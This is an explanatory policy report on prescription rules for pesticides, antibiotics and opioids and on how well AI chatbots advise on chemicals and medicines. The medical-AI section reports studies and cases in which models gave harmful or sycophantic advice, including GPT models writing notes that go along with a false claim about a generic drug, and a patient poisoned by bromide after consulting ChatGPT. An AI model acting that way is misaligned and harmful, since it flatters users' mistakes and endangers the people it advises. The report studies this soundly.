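EPA's best-known case against an online seller involved many more sales. In February 2018 Amazon agreed to pay $1,215,700, or about $300 per violation, to settle nearly 4,000 alleged violations of FIFRA since 2013. Other companies had used Amazon's website and warehouses to sell imported pesticides that EPA had never registered, including insecticide chalk, which a child can mistake for ordinary chalk. Amazon also agreed to refund customers, monitor its site for illegal products and create an online course on pesticide law that sellers had to pass before listing pesticides.

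The course resembles a very limited license, with a private company as the examiner, but it didn't solve the problem. In June 2020 EPA ordered Amazon and eBay to stop selling more unregistered, misbranded or restricted-use pesticides. The government later sued eBay, and a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2024. The Amazon settlement was based on the distribution of illegal products, so it set no standard for what a website may tell customers about using legal ones.

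## Have prescription rules worked for people and animals?

Prescription rules work only when the people who supply the medicine follow them, and pharmacies across much of the world sell antibiotics without the prescription the law requires. American pharmacies mostly insist on one, but the worst failures there have involved licensed prescribers who approved drugs for patients they had barely examined. Results for farm antibiotics have been more encouraging. US sales fell by a third in the year that veterinarians took control of the drugs in feed and water, though sales have since started to rise again.

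### Antibiotics without a prescription

Researchers usually measure illegal sales by sending actors, called "simulated patients", into pharmacies. Each actor describes an invented illness or asks for a particular drug, then records what the staff do. The staff don't know they are being tested, so they have no reason to behave better than usual, as they might when answering a questionnaire.

In 2019, Asa Auta and colleagues pooled 38 studies from 24 countries. Nearly all of the countries required a prescription for antibiotics, but pharmacies supplied them without one in 62 percent of cases. The rate was 78 percent when customers asked for an antibiotic and 58 percent when staff recommended one.

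Later studies have found similar rates in many places. The table's figure for Ho Chi Minh City comes from Do, Quan and colleagues' *Antibiotic dispensing without a prescription across community pharmacies* (2025), and the one for Guangzhou comes from Kuang, Liu and colleagues' *Non-prescription sale of antibiotics and service quality in community pharmacies in Guangzhou* (2020). The pooled estimate for Africa is from *Non-prescription dispensing of antibiotic agents among community drug retail outlets*, and the one for children is from *Non-prescribed antibiotic use for children at community levels*. The Athens results are from *Dispensing of antibiotics without prescription in the metropolitan area of Athens, Greece*.

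| Place | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City, 2023 | Simulated patients with cold symptoms at 352 pharmacies | 83% supplied an antibiotic |
| Guangzhou, China, 2019 | Simulated patients with a respiratory infection at 595 pharmacies | 63% supplied one |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 23 studies, pooled | 69% of requests succeeded |
| Low- and middle-income countries, children only | 39 articles covering 40,450 participants, pooled | 45% used antibiotics without a prescription |
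| Athens, 2008 | Requests for two named antibiotics | 100% success for one, 53% for the other |
| Athens, 2021 | Requests for the same two | One box of the first, none of the second |

The pooled averages combine countries with very different results. In the African review, the share of successful requests ranged from 8 percent in Zimbabwe to 94 percent in Uganda, so the 69 percent average is a poor guide to any one country.

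These studies also don't measure how many antibiotics people obtain illegally. *Global restriction of the over-the-counter sale of antimicrobials* (Llor, Benkő and Bjerrum, 2024) puts the worldwide share at more than half, but a study of pharmacies measures only how often requests for antibiotics without a prescription succeed. Many patients go to a clinic and never make such a request, so the share can be much lower than the success rate. *Prevalence and Associated Factors for Purchasing Antibiotics Without a Prescription Among Patients*, which collects South African studies, includes one from a rural province where only 1.2 percent of 418 antibiotic purchases lacked a prescription. A later South African survey, *Factors associated with inappropriate antibiotic use in South African communities*, put non-prescribed access at 22.8 percent, though that figure may include leftover pills from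 relatives and friends.

Pharmacists who break the rule may still use some judgment. In Spain in 2008, almost 80 percent of pharmacies supplied antibiotics for a simulated urinary infection, but fewer did so for a sore throat or bronchitis, which are usually viral. The Vietnamese pharmacies were less careful, and 83 percent supplied antibiotics for a cold, a viral illness that antibiotics cannot cure.

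Telling customers about the rule seems to achieve little by itself. According to *Sales of antibiotics without a prescription in pharmacies, 2017 and 2021, China*, 91 percent of the pharmacies visited in 2017 had signs saying that antibiotics required a prescription, and 97 percent had them in 2021. Guangzhou's 63 percent sales rate was measured between those two surveys.

Pharmacies in Athens largely stopped selling antibiotics without a prescription between 2008 and 2021. In 2008, researchers without a prescription obtained the common antibiotic amoxicillin-clavulanate every time they asked. They obtained ciprofloxacin about half the time, even though Greece already had extra restrictions on it. By 2021, after new legislation, they could almost never buy either drug. The law may not be the only cause, because in 2020 Greece also began sending electronic prescriptions to patients' phones,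 which made a lawful prescription easier to get.

Easier access to prescriptions matters because strict enforcement can also do harm. A child with pneumonia who lives a day's travel from the nearest doctor may die if a pharmacist refuses to sell an antibiotic without a prescription. A government that stops illegal sales has to provide a lawful way to get antibiotics, much as France needed independent advisers when it stopped pesticide sellers from advising farmers.

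### Florida's pill mills

In the late 2000s, Florida had hundreds of pain clinics, and many were "pill mills", which supplied opioids for cash after little or no examination. Their doctors had licenses and DEA registrations. Many of the doctors also sold the pills on the spot, so no pharmacist saw the prescription. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American physicians who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices practiced in Florida.

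Florida required pain clinics to register in 2010, and police and federal agents raided many of them in early 2011. In July 2011 the state banned most physicians from dispensing Schedule II and III drugs from their offices. Two months later, pharmacies began reporting to the state's new prescription monitoring database.

*Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) reports that overdose deaths fell from 3,201 in 2010 to 2,666 in 2012, a drop of 16.7 percent. The death rate from prescription drugs fell by 23.2 percent, and the rate for oxycodone, the pill mills' main product, fell by about half. Before these changes, overdose deaths had risen by 61 percent in six years.

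A comparison of two years can't separate the effects of Florida's laws from those of other changes in between. In August 2010, for example, the maker of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* cites research that found opioid distribution falling at the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. Delaware started its monitoring program in 2012, Maryland in 2018 and Virginia in 2003, so the programs can't easily explain why the declines coincided.

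Studies that compare Florida with a neighboring state are stronger evidence. Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues (2016) used North Carolina, which had no similar crackdown, to estimate how many Floridians would have died without Florida's crackdown. They concluded that it prevented about 1,029 deaths from prescription opioids between March 2010 and the end of 2012.

Lainie Rutkow and colleagues (2015) compared pharmacy prescriptions in Florida and Georgia and found much smaller effects. A year after the laws took effect, Florida had 1.4 percent fewer opioid prescriptions than expected and 2.5 percent less opioid by volume. The reductions were limited to the patients and prescribers with the highest use beforehand. The effect may have been small partly because the pharmacy data left out pills that doctors sold from their own offices. Together, the two studies suggest that Florida prevented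 many deaths by stopping a small number of extreme prescribers, while most doctors prescribed much as before.

### Databases that prescribers had to check

A monitoring database can influence a prescription only if someone checks it. Li, Brady and colleagues (2014), in *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality*, compared periods with and without monitoring programs in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1999 to 2008. They concluded that the programs had not reduced overdose deaths in most states. At the time, prescribers usually didn't have to search the database, and few did.

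States later began to require prescribers to search the database. Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey (2018) studied older and disabled Americans with Medicare drug coverage, comparing changes in states that adopted a requirement with changes elsewhere. Mandatory checks cut the share of patients who obtained opioids from five or more prescribers by 8 percent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies by more than 15 percent. Databases with voluntary checks had no measurable effect. The results were stronger where prescribers had to check routinely than where they had to check only when suspicious.

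Evidence on deaths is less certain. Deborah Dowell and colleagues (2016) found that states with both mandatory checks and pain clinic laws reduced opioid prescribing by 8 percent and prescription opioid deaths by 12 percent. A 2018 review of 17 studies by David Fink and colleagues found weak evidence that monitoring programs reduce fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies in that review that examined heroin found that heroin overdoses increased after a program began.

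### From prescription pills to illegal drugs

People addicted to a drug still want it after their supplier loses a license. *Hospital admissions among people who inject opioids following syringe services program implementation* reports that opioid deaths in Florida rose after the state closed the pill mills, as people used more heroin and counterfeit pills. By 2021, fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was involved in 50 times as many deaths as in 2010. *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder* reports 7,827 overdose deaths in the state in 2022, almost three times the number in 2012.

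Florida's crackdown cannot have caused most of this increase, because fentanyl also killed large numbers of people in states that never had pill mills. The change to OxyContin, which happened everywhere at once, provides better evidence that users switched. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths afterwards rose most in states where people had misused OxyContin most. If fewer pills had simply meant less drug use, those states should have done better than the others.

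The rules reduced the supply of prescription opioids, but some people who lost that supply turned to more dangerous drugs. The benefit was probably greatest for people who were not yet addicted. Studies that stop two years after a law took effect would miss much of the later harm and some of the later benefit.

### Thirty seconds per refill

The largest federal case against an online stimulant prescriber involved licensed clinicians. Done, a California company, charged patients a monthly fee and connected them with clinicians who could prescribe Adderall, a Schedule II stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing controlled substances and conspiring to defraud insurers. In July 2026 a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and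 fined them $1 million each.

IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) describes how Done, a digital health company, arranged prescriptions for more than 37 million pills. The company limited first appointments to half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants even when they did not believe the patient had ADHD. Its software then generated refill requests for clinicians to sign. Some clinicians earned up to $60,000 a month by signing a prescription every 30 seconds. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and refills continued for people who were in psychiatric hospitals or had died.

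Brody personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 patients without evaluating any patient or opening any record. Each prescription had a licensed person's name on it, and a pharmacist cannot tell from a prescription how long the clinician spent on it.

National pharmacy chains eventually noticed the pattern and began blocking Done's prescriptions in 2022, more than three years before the convictions. The company responded with false claims about its safeguards, and its founder later set up a second business, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the blocks. A grand jury also charged Done itself and a Florida medical practice in December 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Digital health company and medical practice indicted*.

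Another online mental health company, Cerebral, faced similar allegations. In 2024 it agreed to pay about $3.65 million to resolve a federal investigation into business practices that encouraged unauthorized prescribing of stimulants. These cases show that a company can keep the license requirement while removing nearly all of the review that the license is supposed to guarantee. Because prosecutors choose the worst examples, we can't tell from these cases how common the problem is.

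Closing a service like this can also leave patients without medicine they need. When federal agents arrested Done's two leaders in June 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 adults could lose access to treatment, and that some might turn to counterfeit pills containing fentanyl.

### Antibiotic sales for livestock

The main change on American farms came in January 2017, when drug companies finished moving medically important antibiotics in feed and water from over-the-counter sale to veterinary control. The table compares US and British sales. The American totals to 2023 come from FDA (2024), and the 2024 figure is calculated from the 16 percent increase that FDA reported a year later. *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights* gives the British figures, which are adjusted for the size of the animal population.

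| Year | US sales, million kg | UK sales, mg per kg of animal |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9.5 | 36.0 |
| 2015 | 9.7 | 32.5 |
| 2016 | 8.4 | 22.9 |
| 2017 | 5.6 | 19.3 |
| 2020 | 6.0 | 18.7 |
| 2023 | 6.1 | 15.9 |
| 2024 | about 7.1 | 15.6 |

US sales fell by 33 percent between 2016 and 2017, the year the new rules took effect, and such a sudden drop is good evidence that the rules mattered. But sales had already fallen by 14 percent the year before. SEJ's *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024* attributes part of the decline to food companies, many of which had cut their antibiotic use in response to public opposition. Chicken producers had gone furthest. The campaign group Farm Forward calculates in *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026) that sales per kilogram of chicken fell by 55 percent between 2016 and 2024, compared with 17 percent for cattle and 13 percent for pigs.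 The same veterinary rules covered all three, so much of the difference must have other causes.

The 2017 change also ended the use of these drugs for growth promotion, so the sales totals don't show how much of the drop came from that and how much from veterinarians refusing requests.

Antibiotic sales in 2024 suggest that requiring a veterinarian's order has a limited effect by itself. The last over-the-counter antibiotics for livestock became prescription-only in June 2023, but sales rose by 16 percent in 2024, the first full year afterwards. Total sales were still 27 percent below their 2015 peak.

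EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026) reports that meat production grew by less than 1 percent, so raising more animals explains little of the rise in antibiotic sales. The group blames crowded farms, at least in part, but crowding changes slowly, so it is a weak explanation for such a large rise in one year. Disease may explain more of it. Sales per kilogram of turkey rose by 33 percent in 2024, while the respiratory virus avian metapneumovirus was spreading through American flocks, and farmers often use antibiotics against the bacterial infections that follow it. Sales also differ from use, as FDA points out, because a farm or distributor can store a drug for later.

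European sales fell substantially before the current EU rules applied. The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe's *What gets measures gets managed* (2025) credits an earlier monitoring program with contributing to a 50 percent reduction over 12 years. The regulation that banned routine use took effect in January 2022, near the end of that decline. The EU has since changed how it collects the data, and EPRUMA, a European alliance on the responsible use of animal medicines, cautions that the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones.

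Under the new method, antimicrobial sales for food animals rose by about 5 percent in 2024. The European Medicines Agency's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* says that the long decline may be slowing or reversing, and lists stockpiling, disease outbreaks and changes in animal numbers as possible causes of a temporary rise. Changes in animal numbers are the least likely cause, because the total weight of livestock stayed about the same, according to UEVP's *New data released on sales of veterinary antimicrobials*. The agency's next annual report, announced in *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026), again noted a recent increase in sales.

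Cóilín Nunan, who campaigns against the overuse of farm antibiotics, argues in *AMR Awareness Week* (2026) that there is little evidence that EU countries are properly applying the ban on using antibiotics to make up for poor hygiene. The sales figures are consistent with that view but can't confirm it, since they don't show whether the drugs were used to treat sick animals or to make up for poor hygiene.

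In Britain, sales of antibiotics for farm animals fell by more than half in the ten years after 2014, from 36 milligrams per kilogram, although farmers needed a veterinarian's prescription throughout. Most of the reduction came before Britain banned routine use in May 2024. Farming organizations had set voluntary targets for each species, and the government published the results every year. Veterinarians and farmers evidently made different decisions under the same basic prescription rule.

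British sales of animal antibiotics rose slightly in 2025, to 15.9 milligrams, although FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) reports further reductions on pig and poultry farms. According to the government's summary of the 2024 data, antibiotic resistance fell nationally as use declined. But EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026) reports that the share of sampled *E. coli* resistant to several drugs had risen to 29 percent in 2025.

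### Feed orders under inspection

US inspectors have checked whether people follow the paperwork rules for medicated feed. They usually started at a feed distributor, where they compared some veterinary feed directives with the labels and production records. In some cases they then visited the veterinarian and the farmer named on one of the directives.

FDA's *Summary Assessment of Veterinary Feed Directive Compliance Activities* covers fiscal years 2016 to 2018. Of the 456 inspections with a final classification, 414 (91 percent) needed no action, 41 found problems for the business to correct voluntarily, and one led to a warning letter to a feed mill. The share needing no action was lower in 2018, at 86 percent, and that year is the better test because the first two were mainly educational.

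In 2018, 23 percent of the feed labels that inspectors reviewed lacked the required warning that the feed was only for use on a veterinarian's order. This was the most common fault, and more serious errors were less frequent. Production records showed the correct amount of drug in 97 percent of cases, and almost all the orders had a veterinarian's signature. Every veterinarian whose license the inspectors checked was entitled to practice in the state.

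Farmers' results were good, but very few farms were inspected. In 2017, 5 of 20 farmers had used the feed after the order expired, and in 2018 none of 9 had. Inspectors found the farmers through orders on file, so they would have missed anyone who obtained the feed without one. Inspectors checked about 280 distributors in 2018, while more than 9,600 had notified FDA by August 2019 that they intended to sell such feed.

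Inspectors checked whether an order existed, was complete and matched the feed. The inspections were not designed to show whether the animals were ill, or whether the veterinarian had visited the farm recently enough to know.

### Where the rules held

Rules were easiest to enforce when they applied to a small number of businesses. The FDA could change the status of nearly every feed antibiotic by getting 26 drug companies to revise their labels. Florida removed a large source of oxycodone by stopping sales from doctors' offices. By contrast, officials trying to end illegal antibiotic sales in Ho Chi Minh City have to influence thousands of shops.

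Large chains can have a similar effect, because one head office sets the policy for every branch. When simulated patients visited 34 South African pharmacies, the privately owned ones sold antibiotics without a prescription in 80 percent of cases, and the corporate ones never did. The study was small, but it fits the Done case, where a few national chains could block prescriptions across the country.

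Searchable records helped when someone had a duty to search them, but it also mattered whether they searched by patient or by prescriber. Brody's 394,324 pills averaged about 60 per patient, an ordinary month's supply at two a day, so a pharmacist who looked up one of these patients might have seen nothing unusual. A search by prescriber would have shown thousands of patients with the same doctor, a much better reason to ask questions.

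A supplier's power to refuse does little good if refusing loses money and selling carries no risk. Doctors at pill mills profited from the pills they prescribed, and a pharmacist profits from selling an antibiotic for a cold. Even a supplier separate from the prescriber may fail to refuse. In 2013 Walgreens, one of the largest US pharmacy chains, agreed to pay $80 million to settle claims that included its pharmacists filling opioid prescriptions in Florida that they knew or should have known were invalid. The chains therefore had good reason to look more closely when Done's prescriptions reached them nine years later.

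## How good is the advice that AI systems give about chemicals and medicines?

The best chatbots answer general science questions about farming and medicine well. They do worse when an answer depends on the exact text of a label or on facts the user hasn't mentioned. Most published tests used models from 2025 or earlier. AI companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores are a better guide to which questions are hard than to how well today's systems would do.

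### Why two farm tests disagree

AI AgriBench is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, from a consortium that is led by the University of Illinois and includes Bayer, John Deere and Microsoft. More than 20 agronomists reviewed nearly a thousand question-and-answer pairs and kept 416, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's January 2026 launch announcement, *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*.

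*AI-AgriBench* tests chatbots using questions and reference answers that a small AI model wrote from university farm bulletins. Agronomists threw out the weak ones. The chatbot answers each remaining question, and three other AI models compare its answer with the reference answer and score it from 0 to 100.

More than half of the chatbots scored above 90 for accuracy, and several scored above 95. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Models did about as well on questions from bulletins published too recently to be in their training data, so memorization alone doesn't explain their scores.

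An almond grower can't judge from these scores whether to trust a chatbot's choice of miticide. The current version of the benchmark doesn't test choices between products or decisions that depend on a particular farm's data. The model that wrote the questions also had instructions to avoid mentioning particular regions, although pesticide registrations differ by state. The accuracy score can miss a single wrong fact in a long answer, as the developers acknowledge, so it could miss a wrong dose.

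*Battle of the Bots*, an article from GROW, a network of American weed scientists, describes a much smaller test that did cover labels. Four weed scientists from university extension services put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, a nonprofit chatbot built on extension publications. GROW's home page, *Getting Rid Of Weeds*, dates the article March 31, 2026. GROW doesn't say when the scientists ran the test or which versions of the chatbots they used, so the models may be much older than the article.

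ChatGPT scored highest, at 60 percent, and the others scored between 51 and 56 percent. On reading herbicide labels, ExtensionBot scored 43 percent and the other three scored between 19 and 33 percent.

These percentages are shares of the maximum possible points, not of correct answers. The scientists gave 3 points for an excellent answer, 2 for a good one, 1 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one, so a chatbot that gave only good answers would have scored 67 percent. ChatGPT averaged 1.8 points, just short of good. The label scores work out to between 0.6 and 1.3 points, or roughly fair.

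Most of the label answers were incomplete rather than false. All four chatbots correctly answered that growers can use clethodim, a grass killer, in alfalfa. But they left out important details, such as which grasses it doesn't control or the risk that mixing it with other products will weaken it, and none told the user to read the label. DeepSeek made a worse mistake on another question, answering that metribuzin would control pigweeds resistant to atrazine. The two herbicides attack weeds in the same way, so resistance to one can extend to the other.

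ExtensionBot ranked sixth of 27 chatbots on AI AgriBench, according to *Independent evaluation*, a page from the bot's maker, the Extension Foundation. But the weed scientists gave it only 54 percent on the GROW test. The most likely explanation is that AgriBench mostly tests textbook knowledge, while GROW's questions also covered the details of particular products. Human specialists may also grade more harshly than AI judges.

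GROW's test has too few questions to rank the chatbots on labels. If six of the 24 questions were about labels, improving one answer from poor to excellent would raise a chatbot's label score by 17 points.

### Cucumbers, Bengali and garden plants

Leah Fronk and Jim Ladlee of Penn State asked eight AI systems ten questions about growing cucumbers, including some on choosing pesticides. Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) reports that Grok 3 and the free version of Gemini did relatively well, while some others gave answers that could have caused harm under local conditions. According to Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026), the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot ranked lower, and the researchers would not fully trust any of the tools to choose a pesticide or its application rate.

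In this informal review, Fronk graded the answers against the advice Fronk would have given, and neither article includes scores. Penn State has its own chatbot, Tilva, which the extension article recommends to readers.

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) reports a stricter test from Bangladesh, in which models answered questions in Bengali about how to treat crop problems. An answer counted as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched a government publication. Five general models answering from memory were right 12 to 44 percent of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct passage, the models were right 31 to 54 percent of the time, but 4 to 7 percent of answers contained chemical information that the passage didn't support.

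The models were mostly small or old, and exact matching can penalize a sound alternative treatment. The result about sources is still useful because it separates finding the right document from using it properly. When one small model, Llama 3.1, was given the passage, its rate of chemical errors rose from 1.7 to 5.5 percent, apparently because its answers without the passage had been noncommittal.

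High scores on American farm questions may not carry over to other countries. *AgriEval* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 models on questions from Chinese university agriculture courses, and most struggled to reach 60 percent.

Chatbots may recommend chemicals less often than some people fear. In October 2025, Krzyżewska showed four chatbots photographs of 15 unhealthy garden plants (*AI Advice for Amateur Food Production*, 2025). They mostly suggested pruning, hygiene and other preventive measures, and only occasionally a synthetic pesticide. The study measured how environmentally friendly the advice was, so a chatbot could score well even if its diagnosis was wrong.

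### Medicines for people and animals

Medical researchers more often compare AI with working professionals. David Wu and colleagues (2025) used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated how much each possible next step, such as a drug or a test, would help or harm the patient. The worst of the 31 AI models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22 percent of cases. The best models scored about 10 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians.

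About three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions. The weed scientists also complained about omissions in answers about labels. Omissions are hard for a layperson to notice, because everything in the answer may be true.

Patients may also get less from a good model than a physician would. In a randomized trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and some with whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using those models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than the group without a chatbot. Users left out important details or didn't act on correct suggestions. The trial used models from 2024 and tested diagnosis and the choice of where to seek care, so it is only indirect evidence about medicines.

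A chatbot can also go along with a user's mistake about a drug. Shan Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write notes telling people to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent because the brand had new side effects. The request made no sense because the two are the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. Three GPT models complied every time. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should recall the facts first, GPT-4o refused nearly every request, using knowledge it already had but had not applied without those instructions.

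Good tests of veterinary drug advice are harder to find. *Can ChatGPT diagnose my collapsing dog?*, from 2023, found that ChatGPT's reasoning sounded logical but led to the wrong diagnosis in quite a few cases. The study covered diagnosis, not treatment, and the model it tested is long out of date. A useful test would include questions about drugs that are safe for one species and dangerous for another, and about withdrawal periods after a change of dose.

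### A poisoning, a lost crop and a lawsuit

The best-known case of harm involves bromide, once a common ingredient in sedatives. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he arrived at an emergency room hallucinating and claiming that his neighbor was poisoning him. He spent three weeks in the hospital.

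The poisoning is a medical finding, but the evidence for ChatGPT's part in it is the patient's account. The doctors never saw the conversation, and the Jerusalem Post quotes them as saying that they "will never be able to know with certainty" what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer to a different question from the one he meant to ask.

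Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by citing its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

A Chinese case from August 2026 is closer to the work of a pest control adviser. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* reports that a 67-year-old farmer named Wu had followed a chatbot's advice for months with good results. He then sprayed his sesame with a mixture it recommended for weeds and insects, and the seedlings began dying the next day. Agricultural experts said that one of the herbicides was mainly for broadleaf weeds in soybeans, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant. The story comes from a single Taiwanese report, and machine translation has garbled the names of the chemicals. If the story is accurate, Wu had stopped checking the chatbot's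 advice because it had worked before, which made the bad advice more dangerous.

In the third case, no court has yet decided what happened. On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in February, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her seizure medicine and was effectively practicing medicine without a license, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. The complaint states that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The court would have to establish what ChatGPT advised, whether she followed that advice and whether stopping the drug contributed to her death. The allegations in a separate lawsuit, which CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical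 advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covered in July, are also unproven.

Cases like these show how advice can go wrong, but they can't show how often. People rarely report a correct answer about salt.

### What would catch each kind of error

| Error | A better model | A better source | A human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or foreign label | Rarely | Yes, if it holds the current local label | Yes, if the person reads that label |
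| Wrong product | Often | Usually | Usually |
| Wrong arithmetic | Often, and a calculator more reliably | No | Yes, if the person redoes the sum |
| Missing facts about the case | Partly, by asking questions | No | Only if the person obtains the facts |
| Answers that change | Partly | Partly | Only if the person can tell which answer is right |

A more capable model will not by itself solve the problem of outdated labels. Michael Flessner, one of the weed scientists, told GROW that many versions of a label circulate online, but only the one on the jug matters. Even if a model is trained on every version, it has no information about which jug the farmer bought. Labels are also changing. In October 2026, GROW warned growers that herbicides were coming out of EPA review with new restrictions.

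A pesticide can be legal in the country where most of a chatbot's training text comes from but illegal where the farmer asking for advice lives. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) lists banned pesticides among the risks of general chatbots and notes that approved formulations differ from place to place.

Whether a better source helps depends on the question. AI AgriBench found no significant gain from letting models search farm documents before answering, presumably because they already knew the general agronomy. By contrast, *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a study of a farm advice system for Ghana, tested compliance with official rules. Adding a structured database raised the share of compliant answers from 71 to 83 percent, and an automated check raised it to 89. An AI judge did the scoring on simulated questions. Even so, about one answer in nine still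 broke a rule. (Systems built specifically to check labels may do better.)

Recommending the wrong product, as in the sesame case, is the error most likely to become rarer as models improve, because it often contradicts basic facts about the crop. It is also easy to catch: anyone asking an agronomist or checking a current label would have learned at once that the herbicide was unsuitable for sesame.

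Arithmetic mistakes can be serious even when the drug is right. Suppose a child weighs 26 pounds, or about 12 kilograms, and should get 15 milligrams of acetaminophen per kilogram. The dose is 180 milligrams, or 5.6 milliliters of a liquid with 160 milligrams in every 5 milliliters. If a chatbot treats 26 pounds as 26 kilograms, it will recommend 12.2 milliliters, more than twice the right amount. A calculator that requires a unit for the weight will probably prevent that mistake, but a label or textbook won't. When Alex Goodell and colleagues (2025) gave language models purpose-built calculators for clinical tasks such as risk scores, the share of wrong answers from a GPT-based model fell from 64 percent to about 5 percent.

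Missing facts are harder to deal with, because the answer may be correct for the question as asked. An owner who asks how much flea treatment to give a ten-pound pet may get the right dose for a small dog. If the pet is a cat and the product contains permethrin, that dose could kill it. The chatbot should first ask which animal it is. According to CropWizard's *Benchmarking Research and AI AgriBench*, *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark built from real conversations between farm experts and the public, tests whether a model can judge when to ask for clarification and when to answer. Tests that put all the relevant facts in the question don't measure this skill.

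A human check doesn't automatically supply the missing facts either. A pharmacist who reads a chatbot's recommendation knows only what the patient typed.

The last error in the table is the easiest for a user to discover, by asking the same question again. Bill Curran, another of the weed scientists, found that the chatbots often gave different answers the second or third time. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a larger experiment, not about chemicals, in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 scientific hypotheses was true. Its accuracy was 76.5 percent in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

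Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct dose in 90 percent of tries and the same wrong dose otherwise. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least two out of three are correct is:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 percent

If the chatbot is right in only 40 percent of tries, the same method lowers its accuracy to 35.2 percent.

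A model can also be consistently wrong. The Extension Foundation summarizes an experiment by Prestegaard-Wilson and Vitale (2025), who asked three OpenAI models whether five acres per cow and calf was enough land. They repeated the question 1,000 times per model for counties in Texas and Florida. Accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 99.8 percent depending on the model, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave almost opposite answers. A rancher using the least accurate model would have seen the same mistake nearly every time, so comparing two models would have been a better check than repeating the question.

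### Who is the right comparison?

The farm tests graded chatbots against what a specialist would say with time to think. Few working advisers would get full marks by that standard, and neither GROW nor Penn State tested advisers on the same questions. California doesn't publish how often advisers' recommendations conflict with a label, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT's answers about labels are worse than a busy adviser's.

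Researchers have measured human error much better in medicine. Tim Dornan and colleagues (2009) found errors in 8.9 percent of about 124,000 medication orders in English hospitals, although staff corrected most of them before they reached a patient. In English general practice, Tony Avery and colleagues (2012) found prescribing or monitoring errors in about 5 percent of prescriptions, and severe errors in about 1 in 550.

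Comparing these figures with the 22 percent for the worst AI model does not show that physicians are safer. The English researchers counted errors in ordinary prescriptions, most of them probably routine, while Wu's cases were difficult enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion. A fair comparison would give both advisers the same cases, the same information and a realistic amount of time. Agreement with physicians, the measure reported for Utah's AI prescribing program, also has a weakness, because an AI system can agree with a physician who is wrong.

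Hurried professionals can perform badly. In 2016, reporters from the *Chicago Tribune* took prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs to 255 pharmacies, and 52 percent dispensed them without warning of the interaction. A chatbot with the patient's full list of medicines could plausibly do better, and researchers could test it with the same pairs of drugs. It would be even easier to do better than the clinicians at Done who signed a refill every 30 seconds, but a legislature should not base its standard on them.

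AI can also check clinicians' decisions. In Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) gave some clinicians an AI tool that reviewed their decisions and warned of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study, in which OpenAI took part, did not find a clear improvement in patient outcomes. Because the clinicians kept the final decision, the result supports using AI for a second opinion and doesn't show that it could replace them.

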